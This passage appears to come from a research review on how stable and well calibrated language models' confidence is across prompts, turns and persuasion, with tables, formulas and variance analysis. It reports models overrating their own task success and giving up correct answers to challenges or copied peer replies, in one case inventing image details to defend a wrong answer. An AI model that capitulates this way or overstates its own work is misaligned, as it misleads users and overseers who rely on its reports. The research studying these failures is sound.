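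A cleaner experiment would give the finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the same model, with no side and no instruction to persuade, and ask it for the probability that each side won. If the copy's estimates add up to about 1 and the debaters' estimates add up to 1.5, the excess comes from taking part. A second copy could then read the same transcript with a note saying that it had written one side's speeches. Any increase for that side would measure the effect of authorship, and the rest of the excess would come from the role. The debates run by He and colleagues can't settle this because the debaters never rated their own chances.

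### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the debate test on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which models estimate their own success at practical tasks. These studies have to measure how often the model succeeded, because there is no opponent whose rating could be added to the model's own.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models from late 2025 and early 2026, then had the same models inspect the finished work and estimate the probability that it was correct.

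| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models' estimates were 34 to 55 points too high, even though nobody had asked them to advocate for anything. A prompt that cast the model as a critic of the work produced the best-calibrated estimates, which fits the idea that a role can push confidence up or down. *Blind Spots*, published in October 2026, also found that every model overestimated its chances of success on command-line tasks before starting them. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in 2026, overestimated by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

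It is less clear whether confidence keeps rising during a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for a confidence estimate at each step of long programming tasks. Claude models became more overconfident as the tasks went on, while most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting which attempts would succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence fell during long tasks that required tools, the opposite of the debate result. It was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, compared with an actual success rate of 31%. The difference may arise because tools return error messages and failed searches, which are hard for an agent to dismiss, whereas a debater's only negative feedback is an opponent's speech, which it must then rebut.

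## Objections and extra turns that carry no information

A user can object to an answer without giving an argument, for example by asking "Are you sure?" In an early test of such objections, the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) followed a model's answer with a short challenge and recorded whether the answer changed.

A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) therefore count capitulations (changes from a right answer to a wrong one) separately from corrections (changes from wrong to right). In September 2026 they tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on pictures, such as stacks of blocks, drawn by a computer program. The program calculates each right answer from the coordinates it uses to draw the picture.

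Each model received the question and its own answer again, followed by one of three challenges. The first was "Actually the answer is" followed by a different answer, the second added a reason to this, and the third was "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." The named answer was correct whenever the model had been wrong, and incorrect otherwise. A control message was only a request for a final answer. The table gives the rates after a challenge, with the excess over the control in brackets.

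| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.3% (6.2) | 37.5% (15.4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 13.1% (10.8) | 31.3% (28.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% (36.2) | 52.2% (35.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0% (37.9) | 61.4% (58.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.3% (66.4) | 59.9% (53.3) |
| Inkling | 72.8% (72.8) | 61.8% (58.2) |

The control makes a large difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which corrected about 22% of its wrong answers when the message only asked for a final answer. The published rates combine all three challenges, so they don't show the effect of "Are you sure?" alone. The researchers also set reasoning effort to low or none wherever the provider allowed it, and models that reason longer might keep more of their right answers.

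A model should yield more often on harder questions, where there is more reason for doubt. Grok 4.6 followed this pattern, abandoning 2.3% of its correct answers to questions that only required looking at the scene, such as counting the blocks in a stack, and 26.4% of its correct answers to questions about the effect of changing the scene. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 70.8% and 69.1%, so it yielded about as often on the easy questions as on the hard ones.

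### When the answer changes and the confidence doesn't

Jawaid and colleagues collected confidence ratings in a second experiment, in which each model answered a question and then read three replies attributed to peers. In one condition, the replies were real answers from other models. In another, they were three copies of one answer and its justification, which always contradicted the model's own.

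After reading the three copies, GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66.3% of its correct answers, compared with 5.0% in the control, while its mean stated confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951. The largest change in any model's mean confidence, across all conditions, was 0.079, for Claude Sonnet 5 after it read real answers from other models. With the three copies, the largest change was a fall of 0.050.

Unlike in most of the experiments in earlier sections, here the answer itself changes. The stated confidence stays almost the same, which hides a large drop in confidence in the first answer. Even if GPT-5.6 Luna gave every unchanged answer a confidence of 1, its confidence in its changed answers must have averaged at least 0.92, leaving an average of at most 0.08 for the answers it had abandoned.

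Only very strong evidence would justify such a reversal. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model goes from 0.917 confidence in one to 0.951 in the other. Its odds go from 11 to 1 in favor of the first answer to 19 to 1 against it, so the peers' replies would have to be about 210 times as likely if the first answer is wrong as if it is right. A single peer would have to be right 99.5% of the time to provide evidence that strong. Three independent peers would each have to be right about 86% of the time, but three replies with identical wording seem more like one source than three independent ones.

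A confidence threshold can't catch this failure. In one example from the study, a model reported 0.99 confidence in a right answer and, after the challenge, 0.99 in the wrong answer that replaced it. It justified the wrong answer by describing three holes that weren't in the picture. A system that accepts answers at 0.9 or above would have accepted both.

### When an objection is evidence

Sometimes a model should give way. In the first section's example, users objected to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones, so an objection justified a fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.5. More generally, let $r$ be the probability that the user objects to a wrong answer divided by the probability that they object to a right one. If the model's confidence in its answer is $p$, its confidence after the objection should be

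$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}.$$

A model shouldn't change its answer just because its confidence falls, since "Are you sure?" doesn't indicate which other answer is right. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. After an objection with an $r$ of 2, they become 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The model should be less confident, but its first answer is still its best one. It should switch only if $r$ is greater than 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. With an $r$ of 4, the second answer has the highest probability, 0.45, so the model should switch to it and report less confidence than it originally had in the first.

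How much a model loses by adopting the user's answer therefore depends on how reliable the user is compared with the model. In the experiment by Jawaid and colleagues, any answer the user named was right exactly when the model's was wrong. Inkling was right on about 41% of questions overall, so a user who named an answer would have been right about 59% of the time. Inkling would have done best to adopt every answer the user named.

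The following rough estimates assume that the models were as accurate on the challenged questions as on the whole test. Inkling abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers, yet its accuracy would have risen from 41% to 48%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned right answers at nearly the same rate, but Claude Opus 5's accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's would have risen from 54% to 61%. GPT-5.6 Sol had more wrong answers to correct, and it corrected a larger share of them.

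In ordinary use, a model can't look up how reliable a user is. It may have some clues, such as the user's stated expertise, whether their earlier objections were sound, or a checkable reason for the current objection. Without such clues, the model can reasonably recheck its answer and, if it finds no error, keep the answer with somewhat lower confidence.

### Persuasion over several turns

Persuasive messages are harder to classify than bare objections because they appear to contain evidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used GPT-4o to write arguments for false answers to yes-or-no questions, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Six models from 2024 each received up to four turns of persuasion.

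A model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer when asked again. So after each turn, the researchers asked the model the question separately, restricted the reply to "Yes" or "No", and read the answer from the token probabilities. They left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns.

The robustness score is the percentage of questions on which persuasion didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 and Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3. For the Llama model, 82.5% of the changes happened at the first persuasive turn. Larger models weren't always more resistant. Averaged over three sets of questions, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 49.3 and Qwen 2.5-72B scored 32.5.

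The researchers kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, so that changes wouldn't simply reflect questions with uncertain answers. But a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for a model with 3 billion parameters, so some of the smaller models' changes may have come from answers they were never sure of.

In one variation, the persuader claimed to be a supervisor, which is weak evidence of knowing the answer. The effect varied by model. On the factual questions, robustness fell from 45.3 to 31.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, rose from 8.9 to 27.4 for Mistral 7B and hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini.

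Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner, although Huang and colleagues had expected that it might help them resist. This may be because a request for confidence works like a mild objection, since people rarely ask how sure someone is unless they have some doubt.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations in which persuasion had succeeded. Robustness reached 98.6 for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 35.7 to 79.3 for Mistral 7B, but the Llama models stayed below 14. High resistance to false arguments isn't enough for users, because a model that never changes its answer can't be corrected when it is wrong.

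### Praise and criticism before the question

A remark can also come before the model has answered anything. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* placed short remarks before classification questions for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Some remarks were critical, such as a complaint that the model's last answer was full of mistakes, some praised that answer as perfect, and some were irrelevant, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

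| Remark | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence. Most of the rise seems to come from having an extra sentence in the prompt, because irrelevant remarks raised confidence by 0.22 points. Praise raised it by 0.16 points more than that, and criticism by 0.04 less. These effects are small. The largest, 0.38 points for praise, is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

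The study reports how closely stated confidence followed token confidence, but not whether the remarks changed token confidence itself. The correlation between the two was already weak and fell by up to half. Telling the model to make its stated number reflect its token probabilities had no significant effect on either measure. The remarks may also have changed some answers, so part of the rise in stated confidence could come from comparing confidence in different answers.

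### Irrelevant passages

Longer irrelevant texts can have the opposite effect. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with passages labeled as evidence. In the irrelevant condition, the passage belonged to another question in the same set, so it should not have changed the models' confidence.

| Model and questions | Confidence without passage | Confidence with passage | Accuracy without passage | Accuracy with passage |
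|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | 0.851 | 0.714 | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trivia | 0.827 | 0.690 | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 | 0.861 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.915 | 0.878 | 94.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers tested GPT-4o on only 200 questions per set. Its accuracy fell by six answers on one set and one on the other, which could be due to chance. Confidence also didn't fall in every case. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated confidence rose slightly on math problems, and sampling agreement didn't show the same drop as the other measures.

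GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence fell by about as much as its accuracy, so unlike in the peer experiment, confidence reflected the overall decline in the answers. It wasn't a reliable guide to which answers were worse, though. On the science questions, mean confidence was 18 percentage points above accuracy both with and without the passage, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.18 to 0.26.

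A passage that argued for a wrong answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence on science questions much less than an irrelevant passage did, to 0.827, while its accuracy fell to 57.2%. False evidence gives the model a new answer to be confident in, which an irrelevant passage usually doesn't.

The label may explain part of the effect. A reader would reasonably expect a passage presented as evidence to help answer the question, so an answer unrelated to the passage looks suspicious. When Kim, Kim and Thorne used passages from a different set of questions, such as math solutions paired with science questions, confidence and accuracy moved back toward the levels measured without a passage. A model can probably dismiss a passage more easily when it is obviously out of place.

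The experiment also didn't hold the answers fixed, so some of the fall in confidence may come from new, worse answers rather than lower confidence in the old ones.

### Do extra turns raise confidence by themselves?

In a long conversation, useful information and turns that carry no information build up together. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, separated the two using guessing games. In one game, GUESS, a model has to name a city from clues such as its continent and climate. The model guesses after every clue, and the researchers measure its confidence in that guess.

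Confidence in the current best guess should tend to rise as clues arrive, because the model can change its guess. This is consistent with the martingale property, which implies that confidence in a fixed guess shouldn't rise on average. Suppose three cities are equally likely and a clue rules out one of them. The best guess then has a probability of 1/2, up from 1/3. A city picked before the clue would end up at 1/2 two-thirds of the time and at zero one-third of the time, so its average probability would still be 1/3.

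The researchers measure the rise with Kendall's tau. For a conversation with $L$ turns, they compare every pair of turns and count the pairs in which the later confidence is higher, $N_{\text{up}}$, or lower, $N_{\text{down}}$:

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{up}} - N_{\text{down}}}{L(L-1)/2}.$$

If confidence goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Confidence should sometimes fall, so a tau of 1 in every conversation isn't ideal. If a model gives three cities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and a clue rules out the most likely one, its confidence in its top guess should fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

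To measure calibration in conversations of different lengths, they first divide each turn's number by the length of its conversation. Turn 2 of 4 and turn 4 of 8 both count as halfway. They then sort the turns into $B$ groups by this position and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

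If two groups have average confidence of 0.5 and 0.9 and accuracy of 0.2 and 0.8, InfoECE is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence instead. Within an InfoECE group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, so a model can get a perfect score even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

As a control, the researchers replaced the latest clue with an exchange that contained no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game. P(Sufficient), a measure the researchers introduce, is the probability the model assigns to the claim that the clues are enough to show that its guess is the only possible answer.

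| Measure | InfoECE | Tau | Confidence before | After an empty turn | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Sampling agreement | 0.57 | 0.03 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B mostly passed this test on the first three measures, but other models didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, an empty turn raised P(True) from 73.6% to 85.4%, slightly more than a real clue did. For Qwen 2.5 72B, an empty turn raised P(True) from 52.0% to 66.6%. Across four models, five measures and two games, an empty turn changed confidence significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about two. Real clues did so in 27. The direction of the change varied, and in a game of twenty questions, empty turns lowered P(True) on average.

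P(Sufficient) often falls after an empty turn, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues count in its favor. By the standard of invariance, this is a fault, because clues that were 14.3% likely to be sufficient before an empty turn are still 14.3% likely to be sufficient afterward. The measure's excellent InfoECE is also partly due to the game. Llama 3.1 70B was right on only 18.6% of turns, so a question it usually answers with a low number will give a confidence close to its accuracy.

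The format of the conversation also affects confidence. Putting the same clues into a summary in a single prompt changed accuracy little, but P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B on the city game fell from 80.7% to 51.6%. In twenty questions, P(Sufficient) for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 63.1% to 13.2%. These models are all from 2024, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer ones have the same problem.

### Calibration at each turn

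*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, ECE@T, which is ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn $T$. Combining turns can hide errors, because underconfidence on one turn can cancel overconfidence on another. For example, if a model's confidence is always 0.8 and its accuracy is 95% on the first turn and 65% on the second, ECE is 0.15 on each turn but zero when the turns are combined.

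Three small models answered factual questions, then received a persuasive message urging them to change their answers. The table gives ECE for token confidence on trivia questions. The last column shows the second-turn ECE with MTCal, the proposed remedy.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | All turns combined | Turn 2 with MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.223 | 0.031 |
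| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.078 | 0.092 |

Calibration got worse after persuasion in all three models. Much of the problem doesn't show in the combined calibration error, which for Qwen and Gemma is lower than the error for either of the first two turns. Llama became more overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, averaged across three sets of questions, it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

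MTCal is a small network that takes the language model's internal activity as input and outputs a confidence. To train it, the researchers group the answers at each turn by token confidence and use each group's accuracy as the target for every answer in the group. The network can therefore learn that a token confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy after a challenge than before one. Training requires answers marked right or wrong, and the network might fail on kinds of persuasion absent from its training data.

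MTCal also improved ECE more than it improved usefulness. For Llama on trivia questions, it lowered the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.200, while always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Every answer in a group has the same target, so the training does little to separate right answers from wrong ones within it.

MTCal corrects the confidence but doesn't stop the model from abandoning a right answer. To address this, Zhang, Li and colleagues add ConfChat, which uses the corrected confidence while the model writes. It scores each candidate token by a weighted average of its usual probability and the confidence MTCal assigns to it. On later turns, it also considers the candidates from the first turn, so an answer with high confidence before the challenge can still be chosen after it. The researchers report that ConfChat made answers more accurate in persuasive conversations.

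## Separating random scatter from systematic shifts

One confidence report under each of two wordings isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the wording from random scatter. An experimenter can separate them by fixing the answer to each question and asking for the model's confidence in that answer several times under every prompt, each time in a new conversation. Statisticians call this a crossed design. With 100 questions, five prompts and four repetitions, it takes 2,000 requests.

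If $c_{ijr}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under prompt $j$ on repetition $r$, then

$$c_{ijr} = \mu + q_i + p_j + (qp)_{ij} + e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all reports, $q_i$ is the difference that the question makes, $p_j$ is the amount by which the prompt moves confidence in every answer, $(qp)_{ij}$ is a further shift that this prompt causes on this question only, and $e_{ijr}$ is whatever changes from one repetition to the next. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

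$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{qp}^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

The variance between questions, $\sigma_q^2$, reflects how much the model's confidence differs between answers, which is what a user wants to know. The variance between prompts, $\sigma_p^2$, is large if some wordings raise or lower confidence on all questions. The interaction, $\sigma_{qp}^2$, is large if a wording raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others. Both $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_{qp}^2$ measure systematic shifts, because the same wording produces the same shift every time. The variance between repetitions, $\sigma_e^2$, measures random scatter and equals the square of the within-question standard deviation from the repeat test.

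The scatter is the easiest part to estimate. It is the variance in stated confidence between repetitions of one question under one prompt, averaged over all combinations of question and prompt. The average of four repetitions still contains a quarter of that variance, so the experimenter has to subtract that quarter before attributing the remaining differences to the prompts. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies this method, analysis of variance, to models' preferences and calculates how much a model's ordering of outcomes changes with how the question is asked.

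### An invented example

In a made-up example, the variance is 0.030 between questions, 0.004 between prompts, 0.006 for their interaction and 0.010 between repetitions. The table shows the variance that remains after averaging five reports in two ways.

| Source of variance | Single report | Five repetitions, one prompt | One report under each of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
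| Prompts | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| Interaction | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0012 |
| Repetitions | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Share from questions | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The share in the last row is the reliability of the measurement. For a single report it is 0.030/0.050, or 0.60, so 40% of the variance is unrelated to the question. Both kinds of averaging require five requests per answer, but using five prompts removes far more of the unwanted variance.

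The terms $\mu$, $q_i$, $p_j$ and $(qp)_{ij}$ are the same in every repetition under one prompt, so averaging $k$ repetitions leaves the prompt's shift unchanged. The $k$ scatter terms are independent, each with variance $\sigma_e^2$, so their average has variance $\sigma_e^2/k$. More repetitions under one prompt can therefore raise the reliability to at most 0.030/0.040, or 0.75.

With $m$ prompts and $k$ repetitions under each, the unwanted variance is

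$$\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{qp}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}.$$

For a fixed number of requests, $mk$, the second term doesn't change, so it is best to use as many prompts as possible and send each one once. The experimenter still needs some repetitions to measure the scatter. Adding prompts doesn't reduce a shift that they all share.

The right measure of reliability also depends on the use. A system with a fixed threshold has to account for $\sigma_p^2$, but one that only ranks answers under a single prompt can ignore it, because the prompt shifts the confidence reports for all the answers equally. For ranking, the reliability of a single report is then 0.030/0.046, or 0.65.

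Setting the temperature to zero almost eliminates $\sigma_e^2$, but Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides a model's uncertainty rather than removing it. If "80" and "90" are almost equally probable, the software will always pick the same one under a given prompt, and a slight rewording may make it always pick the other. The scatter then becomes interaction, which repetition cannot average out.

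A variance also measures the size of the shifts but not their direction. That is enough when the wordings are interchangeable, but an experimenter studying the effect of a particular condition should report the mean difference it makes. In the example, with five repetitions in each of two conditions, the per-question differences would have a variance of 2 × 0.006 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.016 around their mean. Over 100 questions, the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.016/100), or about 0.013, so a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect.

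### More questions don't remove a shared shift

Suppose the experimenter reports the model's average confidence over 1,000 questions, each asked once under the same prompt. The terms that vary from question to question add only 0.046/1,000 to the average's variance, but the prompt term still adds 0.004. The true standard error is 0.064, while a calculation that ignores the prompt term gives 0.007. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the design effect, the ratio of the full variance of models' labels to the part due to sampling alone.

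Messing found the resulting false precision in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Judge models scored the same pairs of replies. With one judge and one prompt, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving their centers.

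### Estimates from real experiments

The most complete crossed experiments measure scores and labels rather than confidence. For stated confidence, the correlation between two reports gives a rough estimate of reliability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence a model gave along with its answer to the confidence it gave in a later run, when the prompt supplied that answer. The correlation was 0.63. Because the two requests differed, the variation that the reports don't share includes interaction between question and request as well as random scatter.

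If the errors in such reports are independent, averaging five reports, each with a reliability of 0.63, would give a reliability of 5 × 0.63/(1 + 4 × 0.63), or 0.89. Noise in the stated confidence isn't the main reason it correlates only weakly (0.29) with the earlier token confidence. If the statements were perfectly reliable, the correlation would rise only to 0.29/√0.63, or 0.37.

Low reliability can also make a model seem to have more information than it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had, also knowing the decision wouldn't help predict the diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. Scatter could account for some of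 this, because a noisy report loses information that a separate decision may still reflect, even if the same steady belief is behind both. Repeating the experiment with several reports averaged for each patient would show how much of the discrepancy remains.

The effect of wording on accuracy varies widely between studies. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered prompts without changing their meaning, using edits such as typos, added quotation marks and paraphrases. They split the variance in whether a model's answer was correct into variance between questions and variance within questions. Variance within questions was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

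They ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that the part within questions therefore includes scatter, which makes it an upper limit on the effect of the prompts. In the invented example, the same calculation would attribute 0.020 of the 0.050 to prompts, but 0.010 of that would be scatter.

Messing got a much smaller figure on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports a small prompt share, although its three prompts used quite different strategies. The prompt share therefore depends on the particular set of prompts as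 much as on the model.

The number of prompt wordings also affects how precisely an experiment can estimate the variance between them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) tests the crossed design on simulated data with 210 items and three wordings of the instructions. The true variance between wordings was 0.362, and the estimates averaged 0.365 over 200 simulations. A single experiment with three wordings can still be far off. If the shifts are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three values has a standard deviation as large as the true variance. With ten values, the standard deviation is still about 47% of the true variance.

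### When correlations mislead

Researchers often check whether a model's confidences agree across two prompts by correlating them. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 under one prompt and 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 under another. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but every confidence is 0.2 higher under the second prompt. A system that shows answers at 0.8 or above would show one answer under the first prompt and three under the second.

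*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation for repeated measurements because it counts systematic differences as well as random ones. The version that requires the numbers themselves to agree is the variance between questions divided by the total variance. Here the variance is 0.0167 between questions and 0.02 between prompts, so the intraclass correlation is 0.0167/0.0367, or 0.45.

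A high correlation between repeated reports can hide scatter as well as a shift. Jhang directly asked Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model released in 2026, for the same estimates twice. The 40 pairs of reports correlated at 0.87, even though the standard deviation between repetitions was about 13 percentage points. The correlation was high because the estimates were spread over most of the scale.

The correlation between reports can also fall when nearly all confidence values are close to the maximum, because they then vary little between questions. For two reports with equal variances, the correlation is $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{qp}^2 + \sigma_e^2)$, which is 0.65 in the invented example. If the variance between questions, $\sigma_q^2$, fell to 0.003, the correlation would be 0.16, although the two reports on any one answer would differ by no more than before.

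Ghosh and colleagues found weak agreement between three formats for expressing confidence: a number, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the 0.60 they had set in advance as the minimum for agreement. Ceiling effects probably explain part of this, because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical reports were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other two formats.

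Crowding can't explain all of the inconsistency, though. The choice had stated payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 2/3. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of these cases. Those passes would be just as inconsistent if every numerical report had been exactly 90.

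### What averaging has achieved

Averaging helps most when it is done over the largest source of error. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, averaging the scores of three judges under five prompts raised agreement with people's votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each reply on a scale. When they picked the better of two replies, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. On MMLU, a design that used two-thirds of its requests for repetitions had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used them for more questions and, once those ran out, more prompts.

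Jhang's pairs show why repetitions add so little to an average over questions. If $k$ reports on the same question correlate at $\rho$, they carry as much information as $k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent reports. For two reports that correlate at 0.87, that is 1.07, so doubling the number of requests adds only 7% to the information about the model's average. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers from models' decisions and stated beliefs how many times worse they treat a missed case than a false alarm. Replacing each stated belief with the average of five changed that ratio by a median of only 1.9%. An estimate based on many cases has already averaged out much of the scatter. Repetitions can help much more with a decision about a single answer.

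Asking for several estimates in one reply can reduce scatter further. When Jhang asked Gemma 4 26B for several estimates and weighted them equally, the variance between repetitions was 5 squared percentage points, compared with 179 for a direct request. Averaging five independent reports would reduce the variance only fivefold, rather than 35-fold. When the model reasoned in writing before giving a single estimate, the repeated reports correlated perfectly. The reduction in scatter probably comes mainly from writing something before settling on a number, though the steadier number could still be wrong.

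Averaging different measures of confidence is less dependable, because each has its own systematic error. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement among three further samples. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash but fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, whose Brier score also worsened from 0.049 to 0.069. There were too few wrong answers for any of these changes to be statistically reliable.

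### Training for steadier confidence

Training can build some of this stability into a single report. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer and state a confidence $q$. The reward was

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by reporting that probability accurately. Scatter around $p$ therefore costs it reward.

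With the reward Damani and colleagues used, expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers. On other kinds of questions it was 0.21, compared with 0.46. They also report that confidence varied less between different lines of reasoning that led to the same answer. But the reward doesn't compare reports under different prompts, so it doesn't directly train the model to ignore changes of wording. The self-consistency loss that Kim and colleagues used has a different limitation, since it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right.

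*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state the agreement among ten samples as a single number. The planned version failed because a filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving training targets that were nearly all the same. An unplanned version without the filter reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. But the model learned to sort answers into two groups rather than give graded confidence, and the researchers trained it with only one random seed.

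### What to report

A study of confidence instability should give readers enough detail to repeat it and to work out which kinds of variance it could detect.

- The exact model and version, with the dates of the tests. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), some of the ratings that models gave to conversations were much less stable between single runs in Gemini 2.5 Flash than in Gemini 2.0 Flash.
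- The sampling settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and provider. Messing cites a study in which accuracy had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs at temperature zero.
- The full text of every prompt, including what the software adds. Kim and Kang note that the standard template for Qwen2.5 inserts a system prompt that the user never wrote. They recommend stating the whole prompt.
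- What stayed fixed, especially the answer, its exact spelling and the rule for marking it correct. In Kim and Kang's experiments, a stricter marking rule changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.181 on average when they scored the answer after a bare question.
- The number of questions, prompts and repetitions, and whether each repetition began a new conversation.

The study also needs a baseline in which the experimenter sends the same request again. In the invented example, with normally distributed variation, two reports under different prompts would differ by 0.16 on average, but even two reports under the same prompt would differ by 0.11. If the manipulation adds a message to the conversation, a neutral message makes a useful second baseline, since an extra turn can change confidence by itself.

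## How instability relates to calibration

An experimenter can estimate every variance in the last section without knowing which answers are correct, but has to know this to measure calibration. A model's stated confidence can be stable but badly calibrated. It can also be well calibrated under every prompt and still change from one prompt to the next on the same question.

### Neither property implies the other

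Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Under prompt A, it reports a confidence of 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. Under prompt B, it reports 0.7 for every question. The model is perfectly calibrated under both prompts, since 90% of the answers at 0.9 are right, 50% of those at 0.5 and 70% of those at 0.7. Yet its confidence in every answer differs by 0.2 between the prompts.

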